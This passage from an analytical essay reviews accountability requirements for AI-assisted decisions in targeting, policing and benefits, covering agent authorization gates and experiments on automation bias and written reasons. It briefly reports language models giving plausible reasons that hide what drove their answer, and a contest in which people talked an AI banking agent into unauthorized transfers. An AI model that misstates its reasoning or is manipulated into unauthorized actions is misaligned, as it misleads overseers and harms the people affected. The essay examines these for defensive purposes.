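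When the system shows its reasoning, a supervisor may read a convincing explanation of why a man is a target without learning what actually led to the recommendation. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models often then chose A for a new question and gave plausible reasons that never mentioned the pattern.

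The international lawyer Davit Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, wants identifiable people to be accountable at every stage of a system's life, from collecting its data to reviewing its use. To show that the expected harm to civilians was not excessive, he calls for a clear record of the information the system used, the options decision-makers considered or rejected, and how they weighed that harm against the expected military advantage. For example, a commander might record that she considered waiting for a lorry to leave a village but rejected this because the drone was short of fuel, which an investigator could then check. An investigator could not tell from a record of the chosen option alone that a safer one existed. Article 57 of the Protocol already requires an attacker choosing between targets of similar military value to pick the one likely to endanger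 civilians least, and a list of rejected options would help to show whether the attacker did so.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. While it lasted, no form or second signature would make such a decision acceptable. States could lift the moratorium only after excluding unreliable data and data gathered in breach of human rights, and making systems predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Systems would also have to work at a speed and scale that their users can mentally keep up with.

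A moratorium avoids the risk that commanders complete a checklist without thinking, but its scope depends on how the word "basis" is interpreted. It clearly covers a model that names a man as a target. It may not cover a model that sorts drone footage for an analyst who then names him, even if the analyst never sees the footage that the model ranked last.

### The military case for speed

Armed forces want these systems partly because delays can be deadly. A rocket launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, and a unit under attack can lose soldiers while someone completes a record. British forces tested a prototype targeting network called ASGARD during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. According to Human Rights Watch, its promoters said it could cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. Delays can also endanger civilians, since a street that was empty when a drone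 filmed it may be busy by the time a long review ends.

Küsters and Conradie accept that an army that reviews every target takes on a burden that its opponent may avoid, and that an unverifiable promise of restraint gives the opponent no reason to change. They suggest partial remedies, such as incident reporting and controls on advanced chips, but admit that checking a model's internal limits is probably harder than counting warheads. They also argue that the duty to protect civilians doesn't depend on what the opponent does, and that mistaken strikes waste weapons and lose support.

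The law requires only the precautions that are feasible in the circumstances, which allows somewhat for urgency. Human Rights Watch argues that a military that creates time pressure by choosing a fast system cannot use that pressure as an excuse. Küsters and Conradie say that the reported targeting errors in Gaza and Iran did not arise from emergencies that ruled out review, though their analysis relies largely on press accounts.

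These replies are convincing for targets that staff prepare in advance. In the Cove scenario, an allied team spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements before the commander got 90 seconds to decide. There may have been a good reason for the short window, but someone could have checked the data and the model during those sixteen hours. The replies are much weaker for a ship facing an incoming missile. Khachatryan proposes varying the procedure to address this. Commanders could approve defensive systems in advance within tight limits of place and time, time-critical operations would need quick but explicit human approval, and the most serious strikes would always get a full review.

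### A software gate for AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a payment service or a database. Since the agent's request passes through other software before it takes effect, that software can refuse it. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes a gate of this kind called the Open Agent Passport:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

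T is the requested action and its details. P is the agent's "passport", a signed file that identifies the agent and lists what it may do. Π is the policy for that type of action. The function returns a decision D (allow, deny or escalate) and a log entry L.

Suppose that an agent at a benefits agency asks to suspend a man's payments for 28 days because of unreported income. The case is invented, but the steps are those of Uchibeke's algorithm:

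1. The software checks that the agent's passport is active. If not, it denies the request.
2. It checks that the passport covers suspending payments. An agent that may only read case files gets a denial.
3. It looks up the policy for suspensions and denies the request if there isn't one.
4. It checks that the passport meets the policy's minimum level of identity verification.
5. It applies each rule in the policy. One rule might deny any suspension longer than 30 days, and another any reason that is not on an approved list.
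6. If the passport requires approval for the agent's actions, the result is "escalate", and a person should decide. Otherwise the result is "allow".

Whatever the result, the software logs the agent, the request, the decision and the time. A digital signature lets readers detect changes. The software signs the decision before returning it but stores the log entry just afterwards, so a crash in between could leave an action with no stored record.

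The check does not use a language model, and the same inputs always give the same decision. If someone tricks the agent into requesting a 60-day suspension, the 30-day rule still applies. The check takes a median of 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, so the objection about speed applies mainly to human approval.

Uchibeke's reference software does not yet implement human approval for requests that return "escalate", the result most like asking the inspector at the stadium. Organisations have to build that step themselves. They must also feed the official's answer back in as new information, because the function would otherwise return "escalate" again for the same request.

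Uchibeke, whose company develops the software, tested the gate in a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorized transfers. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 did, but according to the paper, that policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so a working gate had to refuse everything. The contest is good evidence that persuading the model did not get anyone past the gate. It did not measure how often a realistic policy would allow a wrong transfer or block a right one, which are the errors that matter when an agency suspends someone's income.

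The gate works only if the surrounding software sends every request through it. It also checks each request separately, so an agent could suspend the man's payments for 28 days three times in a row without breaking the 30-day rule. Uchibeke plans to address this in a later version with limits that cover a period of time.

### Approval for one final action

An official's approval can go out of date or end up attached to a different action. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that ties approval to the final form of one action. The AI agent must fill in every detail that matters before the check begins. For example, if the official approves a 28-day suspension and the agent then changes it to 56 days, the software treats the change as a new request.

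The check returns ALLOW only if all of these conditions hold:

- The action fits the original instruction.
- The organisation's fixed root policy permits it.
- The everyday operational policy also permits it.
- Every piece of evidence that either policy requires has the status VALID.

Evidence that is unknown, missing, expired or in conflict with other evidence does not count. Managers can use the operational policy to require more evidence than the root policy requires, but never less. A benefits office under pressure to save money could not use its operational policy to drop a root rule requiring someone to ask the claimant for an explanation first.

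An ALLOW result lets the system issue a single-use "execution grant", and the software checks the conditions again when the agent uses the grant. In a test with one kind of financial transfer, Wu and colleagues made 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant in each of 100 trials. Exactly one attempt succeeded each time. They say this shows that the design can run, not that it is ready for use.

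A requirement for fresh evidence can conflict with a required delay. If a commander must wait ten minutes before striking a target and the drone image expires after five, no strike can meet both conditions unless someone takes a new image during the wait. That may be sensible, since the new image might show children in the street, but whoever sets the two periods needs to set them together.

A gate like this can prove that a rule was followed, but not that the evidence was true. If an employer reports someone else's wages under the claimant's name, the report can still be recent, correctly signed and from an approved source. Its status is then VALID, and the agency wrongly suspends the claimant's payments while its records show no error. Wu and colleagues state that their design does not establish that evidence is true. To learn how often approved actions are mistaken, someone has to compare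 a sample of them with what really happened.

### A decision record with numbers

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, builds that comparison into the authorization. A bank's software gives each payment a fraud score. The bank could approve low-scoring payments automatically, block high-scoring ones and send the rest to analysts, but it may not learn for weeks which payments were fraudulent. In Deng's design, analysts audit a random sample, and the software may act alone on a group of payments only if:

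upper estimate of the past error rate + (assumed change per day × average age of the evidence) ≤ maximum acceptable error rate

Deng tested the design on public datasets with simulated audits. One of its records, for a single day of online payments, contained the following.

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Action the software may take alone | Approve payments with a score of 0.0373 or less; no automatic blocking |
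| Evidence | 6,643 audits, 85 errors, average age 15.21 days |
| Upper estimate of the error rate | 1.906% |
| Allowance for change since the audits | 0% |
| Maximum acceptable error rate | 2% |
| Result for 3,267 payments | 2,777 approved automatically, 490 sent to analysts |
| Analysts' total work | 490 decisions and 308 audits, or 24.4% of payments |

The audits found errors in about 1.3% of cases. The upper estimate is higher because a sample may by chance contain unusually few errors. Once the true outcomes were known, 41 of the 2,777 automatic approvals (1.48%) proved fraudulent, which was within the limit.

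This record comes close to an uncertainty declaration, because it gives a chance of error, the evidence for it and the age of that evidence before the software acts. But that chance applies to a group of payments, not to any single one. It also assumes that fraud has not become more common since the audits, which is why the fourth row is zero. The estimate is only 0.094 percentage points below the limit, so the group would lose its authorization if the rate rose by more than about 0.006 points a day over 15.21 days.

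Deng proves that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Two banks could have identical records up to today, while every payment that the software is about to approve is honest at one and fraudulent at the other. In the test, the software could handle 84.4% of online payments on its own with no allowance for change, 53% with a daily allowance equal to 1% of the error limit, and only 5.4% with a daily allowance equal to 2.5% of it. An organisation that wants more automation therefore has a reason to assume that little has changed.

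Blocking a payment is closer to a coercive decision than approving one, because only blocking cuts customers off from their own money. Deng studied three sets of past transactions, and only the cryptocurrency set ever supported automatic blocking. For the online and card payments, every decision to block was left to an analyst.

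## Why a requirement might change decisions, and why it might not

Analysts decide whether to block a payment, and officers whether to make an arrest, partly based on what they stand to gain or lose. A pre-action requirement can change those gains and losses. The model below illustrates how, and all its numbers are invented.

### A threshold for acting

Suppose a police officer is deciding whether to stop someone who may be carrying a weapon. Let p be the chance that the officer is right, B the officer's gain from a correct stop, L the officer's cost from a mistaken one, and c the effort that the requirement adds to every stop. The officer makes the stop when

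pB − (1 − p)L − c ≥ 0

Rearranging this gives the lowest chance of being right at which a stop is worth the officer's while:

p* = (L + c)/(B + L)

B can include praise, promotion and avoiding blame for letting an armed man walk past. L might be a complaint or an awkward talk with a sergeant. With B = 99.5 and L = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5% without paperwork, and a form that takes 3 units of effort raises it to 3.5%. The original threshold is so low because most of the harm from a mistake falls on the person stopped, and that harm enters the formula only if it somehow affects the officer.

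Suppose the officers in one district have 1,000 possible stops: 600 with a 1% chance of finding a weapon, 300 with a 5% chance and 100 with a 20% chance. Without the form, they make all 1,000 stops and find 6 + 15 + 20 = 41 weapons, a hit rate of 4.1%. With the form, they skip the 600 with a 1% chance. Stops fall to 400 and the hit rate rises to 8.75%. Officers miss 6 of the 41 weapons, and 594 unarmed people avoid a stop, or 99 for each weapon missed. The model can't show whether that is a good trade.

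A slightly longer form would have a very different effect. At c = 5, the threshold is 5.5%, which excludes the middle group too. The hit rate rises again, to 20%, but officers now miss 21 of the 41 weapons.

### Paperwork and scrutiny

Paperwork raises c for every stop, right or wrong. Scrutiny raises L, so it burdens the officer only when the stop was a mistake. Without any form, raising L from 0.5 to about 3.6 would also bring the threshold to 3.5%. The difference matters most for strong cases. If an arrest is 80% likely to be right, the form still adds 3 units to the officer's burden, while the extra scrutiny adds about 0.6 on average.

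Scrutiny therefore seems the better tool, but only if someone finds the mistakes. If the 1% audit of face searches in England and Wales were the only way to find them, the officer would have to face an extra penalty of 310 units for each mistake found to raise the average penalty per mistake by 3.1 units.

The reviewer must also be able to recognise a mistake. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2023) discusses situations in which a rational but poorly informed overseer rewards bad actions and punishes good ones, so that stronger accountability makes officials behave worse. Bail is a plausible example, because the public hears about a released defendant who attacks someone but rarely about a harmless defendant who spent months in jail. A judge who answers to that public gains by detaining people, which raises B and lowers the threshold.

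The model also uses the officer's own estimate for p. An officer at the stadium who thinks a flag is 99.5% likely to be right would make the arrest unless the burden of the form exceeded 99 units. An officer who knew the true figure was 15% would still make it if the burden were no more than 14.5 units. The identity check prevented that arrest by changing p, which the tedium of a short form would not have done.

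### Four explanations for similar statistics

Suppose a force introduces the form and its hit rate rises. Officers may have dropped their weakest cases, as above, or the form may have improved their judgement. If their judgement improved, they look harder at the 600 unpromising people, pick out 50 with an 8% chance of carrying a weapon, and let the other 550 go. Those 50 have four of the group's six weapons.

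Displacement would make the recorded figures look even better. Officers would still approach all 600, but they would call it a chat and record a stop only if they found a weapon. Stock phrases wouldn't improve even the recorded figures. Once officers learn a sentence that every sergeant accepts, the effort falls from 3 units to 0.2, the threshold drops to 0.7%, and officers make all 1,000 stops again.

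| What happened | Recorded stops | Weapons found | Hit rate | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 1,000 | 41 | 4.1% | |
| Fewer weak cases | 400 | 35 | 8.75% | The missing stops are those with the thinnest grounds; similar cases have the same hit rate as before |
| Better judgement | 450 | 39 | 8.7% | The hit rate rises among cases that used to look alike; stated chances match results more closely |
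| Displacement | 406 | 41 | 10.1% | Complaints don't fall; body-camera footage shows encounters that have no record |
| Stock phrases | 1,000 | 41 | 4.1% | Perhaps a brief fall at first; the same wording recurs, and the reasons given do not predict what officers find |

The best figures in the table come from the force that changed nothing on the street. The hit rate also can't distinguish better judgement from caution, because it differs by less than a tenth of a percentage point between them. The number of weapons found is more informative, but only if the supply of possible stops has stayed the same. A real force would probably show some mixture of all four, which is one reason records such as those of New York's weapon stops are hard to interpret.

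### When having to explain improves thinking

Better judgement is the hardest of these results to produce, because making a decision more burdensome isn't enough. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of psychological research, concluded that expecting to justify themselves encourages people to think self-critically mainly when they learn of this before forming an opinion and do not know their audience's views. The audience should also be well informed, want accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about how people reached a decision than what they decided.

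*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) offers a theory of why these conditions matter. People who know what their listener wants to hear can save effort by saying it, while those who don't know must anticipate objections and may find a valid one. People who have already taken a position tend to look for arguments to defend it.

A form completed before the action can therefore still come too late to affect the decision. An officer who has chased a flagged man across a car park has made up his mind by the time he starts writing. If he knows his inspector wants more arrests, he also knows what to write. It would probably help if he recorded what he could see for himself before learning what the system reported, and if the form went to a reviewer whose views he couldn't predict. Most organisations don't work like that, and Tetlock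 told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, give a reason to doubt that favourable laboratory results would carry over to a police station. Experimenters usually did not tell participants which methods the evaluator would approve, so the safest course was to think broadly. Staff in a real organisation soon learn what a good form looks like. They may then follow the accepted method even when it is defective, and stock phrases start this way. In *Do the Right Thing*, a simulation with advertising professionals, accountability sometimes led people to emphasise what their audience would accept over what was most accurate.

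Judging officials by results instead would invite a different kind of manipulation. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. They adjusted the timing of shipments so that earnings kept rising. A police force that rewarded hit rates would give its officers a similar reason to record only the stops that succeeded.

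Tetlock and Mellers wrote about US intelligence analysts, whose official standards already required them to express their uncertainty properly. They report that advocates of judging by results fear such rules decay into "Potemkin-village facades" of rigour that exist to deflect outside critics. They think some accountability for results can offset some of the failures of accountability for procedure, but they want any new system tested in controlled field trials first. Their view seems right for uncertainty declarations. If "moderate confidence" appears on every form, it is a stock phrase, and the obvious way to detect this is to compare the stated chances with what happened.

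### The official who takes the blame

A signature shows who approved an action, but that may not be the person who could have prevented the mistake. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the moral and legal blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

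Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, so operators inferred it from a tank that misleadingly stayed full. They decided there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, a Los Angeles Times headline attributed the accident primarily to human error.

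Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Elish's concept can apply even when the operator is at fault, because her concern is that focusing on the operator's mistakes hides the role of people who had as much control or more.

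The stadium inspector could easily end up in this position. If 590 forms arrive during a five-hour event, the inspector has about 30 seconds for each. When an arrest proves wrongful, the record identifies the inspector who signed the form, but not whoever chose the match threshold and the staffing level. In terms of the model, L has risen for someone with no time to improve p. The inspector might respond by refusing nearly everything, or by making each form easy to defend. Recording who set the threshold and the staffing level would take almost no extra work and would spread the responsibility more fairly.

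Naming no approver is also risky. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* suggests that people may feel less accountable when responsibility is diffuse, such as when a teacher can say that "the model suggested it". This is a reason to still name an approver, provided that person has the time and power to refuse.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

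*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that even the promise of human review can do harm. Of the 41 policy documents Green surveyed, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He found little evidence that people can perform the oversight that any of these policies rely on. Police in London, for instance, judged live face matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

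Green's second objection is that these policies make flawed systems acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, it must be influencing judges in the way that worried the court. He argues that the court should have examined the score's quality and whether it belonged in sentencing.

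Green sees the same evasion after a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false face match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, but the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, which Green reports was wrong 96% of the time by the chief's own admission.

His alternative puts the burden on the institution, in two stages:

1. The agency justifies the system in writing. It must show that the use crosses no "red line", that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual discretion, and that the algorithm is trustworthy for the stakes involved. If staff are to oversee the algorithm, experiments must show beforehand that they can, and that the combination improves decisions.
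2. The public or an elected body reviews the justification and can reject it. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

Much of Green's evidence concerns people who second-guess an algorithm's prediction, a task at which they are often worse than the algorithm. A good reply is that a pre-action requirement can instead make reviewers obtain information the algorithm never had. For example, an inspector who is bad at comparing faces may still notice that the birth date in a passport is wrong.

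Green himself mentions a favourable example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff see a computer-generated risk score when they decide whether to investigate a family. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a period when the tool showed some wrong scores because of a fault. Staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones. This is one agency, and its staff had other information about each family on the same screen or a few clicks away, though an evidence record is supposed to supply that kind of information.

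Institutional approval has the same gap as the American memorandum on high-impact AI, because a council will never hear about an individual case like the man at the north gate. Green wants agencies to prove that human oversight works before they rely on it, but he does not want to abolish it. Agencies could apply the same test to the stadium form.

Part of his argument still holds despite this reply. If a use of face recognition is unjust even when every match is correct, better review will only make that use harder to remove. But his claim about legitimacy is hard to test, because nobody knows how many of these systems governments would have rejected without a promise of human oversight.

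### Reasons that a language model writes

It can take a language model only seconds to fill in a form that asks for the reasons behind a decision. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to have Google software draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and other evidence. A human referee would sign or revise each draft. The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

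That is a 36-fold reduction. Applied to the invented police form, it would cut c from 3 to about 0.08 and the threshold from 3.5% to under 0.6%, so officers would go back to making all 600 of the weakest stops. The forms would probably read better than before, but any deterrent effect of writing them would be gone, and officers would lose any chance to realize while writing that they had no good reason for a stop.

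Pasquale's objection is mainly legal and moral. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), an Australian court held that a minister required to consider people's submissions could not rely on a summary of them. He had to know what the submissions said and form his own view. Pasquale thinks courts should apply similar doctrines to officials who adopt a machine's reasons. His argument doesn't depend on how well the machine writes, since even an excellent summary by a human assistant would have failed the court's test. He makes an exception for simple, low-stakes matters, such as a traffic ticket when a video shows the car running a red light.

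If a referee signs a decision without noticing a factual error, the error may be permanent, because a Nevada court hearing an appeal can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's on some questions.

The case for rubber-stamping rests on workload. Pasquale cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who argues that it can sometimes be a sensible way to get decent decisions at a tolerable cost. A claimant who waits months for a careful ruling may prefer a quick one that is usually right. This argument is fair for benefits that an agency grants, but much weaker for an arrest, where the delay protects the person affected.

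Machine-written reasons can make the agency's decision clear to a claimant, and a reviewer can check the facts in them. But they are poor evidence of why the official acted, because the official may have acted for other reasons or for none. They may not even match what produced the model's own recommendation, as Turpin's experiment with option A showed.

A safer arrangement would reverse the order, with the official writing a short reason first and the model then checking the citations and listing opposing evidence. Green considers promising a related technique in which people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Reversing the order would save much less time than Nevada hoped.

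### The direction of friction

Many agencies add friction at a different point by requiring a written reason when an official disagrees with the machine's output. Green mentions rules that require both a justification and a supervisor's approval for any override. These requirements resemble the stadium form but can have the opposite effect.

Suppose that the software recommends a stop, and that an officer who declines must spend d units of effort explaining why. Doing nothing now has a cost, and the threshold becomes

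p* = (L + c − d)/(B + L)

With the original figures, a form for stopping (c = 3) and an equally long form for declining (d = 3) cancel out, and the threshold returns to 0.5%. If only the form for declining exists, the threshold is below zero, and the officer makes every stop the software recommends, however weak the recommendation.

The effect reverses when the machine recommends against acting. In several US jurisdictions, judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants and detained them. Requiring judges to give reasons for overrides would make those detentions harder, but it would also make it harder to release defendants with high risk scores. Lawmakers who want to make detention harder can avoid this by requiring reasons for every detention, whatever the machine recommended.

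If an agency has good evidence that its staff usually make results worse when they override the algorithm, there is still a case for making overrides harder, because doing so will reduce errors. But disagreeing already takes more effort than agreeing, even with no form to fill in. The official has to read the file, find a reason and risk blame if the algorithm was right. Extra friction doesn't always prevent useful disagreement, though. The Allegheny County staff resisted the faulty scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override some of the high ones.

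## Laboratory experiments on accountability and written reasons

The Allegheny County staff saw faulty scores by accident, but laboratory researchers can plant faults deliberately, choose at random who will have to explain their decisions, and count each group's mistakes. Most participants have been students and the arrests were hypothetical, but these experiments can test one part of a requirement on its own, which is difficult in a working police force.

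### Following a machine in a simulated cockpit

In the 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues at NASA studied automation bias with a simplified flying task. *Automation*, Skitka's report to the agency, describes a version with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button in response to events such as a gauge going into the red. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always right.

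The aid did not flag six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. For another six events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. Students followed these recommendations 3.92 times on average, or about 65% of the time, and only one student never followed any of them.

On average, these students guessed that 82% of the aid's recommendations were correct, when the true figure was 94%. They underestimated its accuracy and still followed most of its bad advice, so warning people that a system makes mistakes may not be enough to make them check it. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A rule that made people ignore the aid would therefore have caused more errors than it prevented.

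Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, used a similar task to test whether accountability would help. They made some students accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, some for how fast they responded and some for how well they tracked the target. A comparison group was not accountable for anything. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed fewer bad recommendations. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have this benefit.

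The likely explanation is that people check whatever they expect to be asked about. If the inspector at the stadium knows that headquarters measures only the minutes he spends on each form, he is in the same position as the students who were held accountable for speed. The students knew before they began that they would be held accountable, but nobody had to approve a response before it took effect, so the experiment tested anticipated review.

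In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), a related experiment by the same group, pairs of students were as likely as individuals to follow bad recommendations and to miss unannounced events. The pairs worked side by side, so the result is a reason for caution about the EU's two-checker rule mainly where the checkers work together.

### Professional pilots

The result for students did not carry over to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline-type pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern afterwards. It does not show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because conscientious pilots may both feel accountable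 and check more often.

The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Professional pilots may also feel responsible for an aircraft already, so that an experimenter's instruction adds little. If so, police officers who already expect to answer for an arrest would gain less from a new form than the student results suggest.

Pilots were also likely to "remember" expected warning signs that had never appeared. A pilot who wrote an honest report after landing could therefore have cited evidence that did not exist. This is a good argument for finalizing the evidence record before the action, even when officials don't intend to mislead anyone.

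*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 students identified figures in a simulated combat task, with the help of an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the experimenters held accountable. This suggests that accountability mattered more when the aid was less reliable. However, the students faced neither the possibility of shooting someone by mistake nor the risk of being shot if they hesitated.

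### Answering for the method or for the result

In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people for probability judgements and made them accountable either for how they reached a judgement or for the outcome. People accountable for their process gave better calibrated probabilities. Those accountable for the outcome did no better than people with no accountability, and their judgements were more erratic.

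This finding suggests that when an officer declares his uncertainty as a number, his supervisor should ask how he arrived at it. The supervisor can still check the officer's numbers against results across many cases, without punishing him for a single unlucky case.

Later work found limits to the benefit. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people combined several clues into one judgement. Process accountability consistently produced better judgements than outcome accountability when each clue counted separately and people could more or less add them up. It had no such advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on another.

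How much one piece of evidence for an arrest matters often depends on other facts. A phone signal near a burgled house is suspicious unless the phone's owner lives next door, and a face match is much less reliable if the photograph was taken on a dark street. An officer who lists each item and adds them up may therefore be wrong, even though the method looks careful on a form.

In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, participants had to justify how they made their judgements, which changed neither their accuracy nor the strategies they used. Across these experiments, process accountability had a modest advantage over outcome accountability in simple tasks, but the results do not support a general claim that making people explain their method improves their judgement.

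### Judges who write their reasons first

The experiments that most resemble a requirement imposed before action involve real officials. *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016), a University of Chicago dissertation, reports four experiments with 184 serving Chinese judges. In the first, the judges considered a case in which a poor man was taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle when he hit someone, who then spent 56 days in hospital. The law required the man to pay the victim's lost income, which was more than he could easily afford. Some judges wrote their reasons before giving a verdict, and the others wrote them afterwards. Those who wrote their reasons first were more inclined to follow the law.

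All the judges in this experiment wrote reasons, so the difference must have come from the order. The inspector's form completed at 19:42 and the same form completed at midnight differ in the same way, and this experiment is the best direct evidence that the order matters.

In two of the other experiments, judges also decided less impulsively, in one after reading arguments in heavier legal language and in the other after answering a hard question about a legal definition unrelated to the case. These results complicate the explanation, because part of the benefit may come from anything that puts a judge in a formal frame of mind. The second result calls for caution, since many similar effects in psychology, in which an irrelevant cue changes a later decision, have failed to replicate.

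Liu found no effect of publicity in the fourth experiment. He told some judges that law students at Peking University would read and discuss their anonymized decisions, and these judges decided much like the others. He suggests that the message may have been too weak, or that anonymous publicity does not work. Of the four experiments, this one comes closest to testing anticipated review, although the judges were anonymous and so had no reputation at stake.

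In a later article, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) tested directly whether writing reasons reduces bias. He gave some judges information meant to make them dislike a defendant. Judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by it than judges who went straight to the decision. A second study found that making judges wait and deliberate had a similar effect, so an agency that requires written reasons might get much of the benefit from the extra time they take.

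In a third study, someone else wrote the reasons, as a law clerk might, and this reinforced the judges' bias. The result is relevant to offices that use language models, such as the Shenzhen court described in *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025). A judge there makes an initial decision, a model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them. The decision comes before the reasons, and the judge does not draft them. Both features led to worse results in the experiments. The article is a case study and did not measure bias, so it is not known whether the procedure makes the Shenzhen judges more biased.

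### Good reasons for bad decisions

Other experiments with Chinese judges give a less favourable picture of written reasons. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, confirmed that legally irrelevant factors could influence judges, then examined how the judges justified their decisions. Judges interpreted legal standards and concepts to suit the result, drew different conclusions from the same facts, and inferred or denied that one event had caused another or that someone could have foreseen it. For example, a judge who disliked a driver could write that the driver should have foreseen the accident, without mentioning the dislike.

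Written reasons can also leave out respectable influences. China's rules prohibit judges from citing earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most judges had said in surveys that precedent played at most a marginal role. In an experiment by Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021), precedent nevertheless had a significant influence. Judges spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes and usually read the cases first, but they rarely mentioned them in their reasons. Similarly, if a police form accepted only approved grounds for a stop, an officer who acted on a colleague's rumour would have to enter a different reason.

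It may seem that Liu's results and those of Liu and Li contradict each other, but they measured different things. Liu counted how far bias moved the decision, while Liu and Li examined the text that accompanied decisions that bias had already moved. Suppose that dislike of the defendant would tip 20 cases in every 100, and that writing reasons first cuts this to ten. The requirement has then halved the problem, but someone who reads the other ten opinions will find plausible legal arguments in all of them. (These figures are invented.)

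Whether the judge decides before or after writing the reasons probably matters as well, since a judge who has already decided is looking for supporting arguments. It may also matter whether the judge knows what is influencing him. A judge who does not realise that he dislikes a defendant has nothing to hide and may correct himself, whereas one who knows that he is relying on a forbidden factor has a motive to disguise it.

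Written reasons therefore seem more useful for improving an honest official's decisions than for exposing a dishonest official's decisions. An auditor needs material the official did not write, such as the two face images, the similarity score and the times in the log.

A decision that follows the law more closely does not always treat people better. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, ran four preregistered experiments on cases in which the formal rule conflicts with what seems fair. According to Katz's research summary, *Judicial decision making*, written justifications moved decisions towards the formal rule and away from fairness in the individual case. This tendency protects a person identified by a face match if the rule forbids arrest on a match alone, but it hurts a claimant who missed an appointment while in hospital if the rule is that anyone who misses one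 loses a month's benefits.

### Signing at the top of the form

Some rules require only a declaration, such as a signed line confirming that the officer has considered all the evidence. In a well-known 2012 study, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people cheated less on a form when they signed a promise of honesty at the top instead of at the bottom. This seemed to show that such a line works if people sign it early enough. The idea was that signing first reminded people of their ethics before they could lie. Governments tried putting the signature first on their own forms.

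Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) could not reproduce the effect in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*. The seven researchers included all five who published the original study in 2012. Their sixth experiment repeated that study's first experiment with about twelve times as many people. Participants solved number puzzles, reported how many they had solved, claimed travel expenses and were paid according to their reports.

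The table gives the effect of signing first on people's reported performance. Here d is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, and a negative number means less cheating.

| Experiment | People | Task | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, first | 101 | Number puzzles and expenses | −1.05 |
| 2012, second | 60 | Number puzzles and expenses | −0.53 |
| 2012, third | 13,488 | Car mileage reported to an insurer | −0.20 |
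| 2020, first | 444 | Dice | 0.11 |
| 2020, second | 408 | Word puzzles | −0.01 |
| 2020, third | 442 | Word puzzles, online | 0.05 |
| 2020, fourth | 743 | Word puzzles, online | −0.05 |
| 2020, fifth | 2,522 | Word puzzles, online | 0.01 |
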